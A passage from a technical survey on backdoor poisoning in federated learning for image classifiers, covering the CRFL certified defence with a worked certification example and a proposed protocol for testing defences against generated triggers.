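The evidence for the defences so far comes from experiments with particular attacks. A certified defence instead comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change a given prediction. *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) gives such a proof for federated backdoors.

In each round, the server averages the updates, scales down the combined model's weights if their norm exceeds a limit, and adds random noise to every weight. After training, it makes many noisy copies of the final model, which vote on the class of each image. The noise makes models with similar weights produce similar votes, so a small amount of poisoning can change only a few votes.

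Suppose that 1,000 copies vote on an image, and 70% say "ship" and 20% say "dog". The sample is finite, so the true shares could be somewhat different. With an error tolerance of 0.1%, the margin is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/0.001)}{2\times 1000}} \approx 0.059$$

The true share is then at least 64.1% for "ship" and at most 25.9% for "dog". Since "ship" still leads, the server returns it with a radius, the amount of poisoning that could not have changed the result. If the two ranges overlapped, the server would return no label.

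The radius measures changes to the training data. It depends on how many examples the attackers altered and by how much, as a share of their data, how many attackers there were and how long training went on. Xie and colleagues say the certificate covers backdoors of limited magnitude. They assume that the attackers train normally on poisoned data, scale up their updates, send them all in one round and then behave honestly. The proof does not cover IBA and Venomancer, which attack over many rounds and choose their own training procedure.

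A more basic limit is that the certificate guarantees only that, on a particular image, the model produced by poisoned training agrees with the one that clean training would have produced. If a generator perturbs a picture of a dog and the clean model already classifies the result as a ship, the certificate guarantees that the poisoned model does too. It bounds the part of the ASR that poisoning adds, which is the part the clean-model control isolates, but it doesn't protect against errors the clean model already makes on perturbed images.

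Xie and colleagues evaluated CRFL on MNIST, EMNIST (handwritten letters and digits) and financial data, with attacks that add a fixed change to the training examples. The server works only on the combined model, so CRFL is compatible with secure aggregation. However, the noise can reduce accuracy, and the method requires a thousand model evaluations for every image.

### A test protocol

The experiments used to test these defences differ too much to compare, and most leave out generated triggers. A common test that includes generated triggers could fix both problems without new theory.

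It should begin with a clean-model control for each defence, and not just one for the whole study, because a defence can change how easy the model is to fool. Let $A_d$ be the ASR on the attacked model under defence $d$, and $C_d$ the ASR on a model trained under the same defence with no malicious clients, with the generator retrained for it. The test should report

$$A_d - C_d \quad\text{and}\quad C_d$$

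The difference between the two rates measures the effect of the poison that got past the defence, and $C_d$ measures the weakness that exists without the poison. Suppose Krum⁺ gives 62% and 60%, while adversarial training gives 40% and 25%. Krum⁺ is then much better at removing poison, because its difference is 2 points rather than 15. Adversarial training still leaves users safer, because attacks succeed 40% of the time rather than 62%. With only a single ASR for each defence, readers couldn't see that Krum⁺ removes poison better. An evaluation should also report clean accuracy and the share of inputs that the system refuses to answer.

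In tests, the attacker should try every wrong class as the target for every test image. Experimenters should report the scores for the easiest and hardest classes as well as the average, because an attacker who can choose the target will choose one that works. For a model with a fixed target, they should repeat the run with different targets.

If the generator takes a latent code, the test should use fresh codes that played no part in training. For each image and target, perhaps 100 codes should be drawn and the number that succeed recorded. Two attacks with the same average ASR of 60% can differ in whether trying again helps. In one, every code works on the same 60% of the images and no code works on the rest, so trying again doesn't help. In the other, each code has an independent 60% chance on any image, so an attacker who can make five attempts succeeds 99% of the time. The same draws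 would show whether the code changes the perturbation at all, and running the attack without the code under each defence would show what the code contributes.

The experimenter should fix the number of malicious clients in the population and let the server sample participants at random. The FLIP tests instead placed four attackers in every round, and *Hammer and Anvil* had all 20 clients take part. The results should include how many poisoned updates the server received, how many it accepted, and the ASR over time, during and after the attack.

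Each setting needs several runs, with the same data split and client sampling in the clean and attacked runs, so that the difference between them reflects the attack. The average alone can mislead. When Fenaux and colleagues fine-tuned with 100 images, the mean ASR over five runs was below 50%, but one run ended at 67.7%.

Finally, the attacker should know the whole defence and train against it. Against Krum⁺, the attacker should optimise the trigger through simulated fine-tuning and pair it with an update that Krum accepts. Against adversarial training, it should train its generator for more steps than the honest clients used, and against a confidence threshold, it should train the generator to aim for confidence above the threshold. It would help to test the attacker both with and without access to the honest updates, because a defence that fails only when the attacker has access may still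 be good enough for a system in which clients can't see each other's updates.
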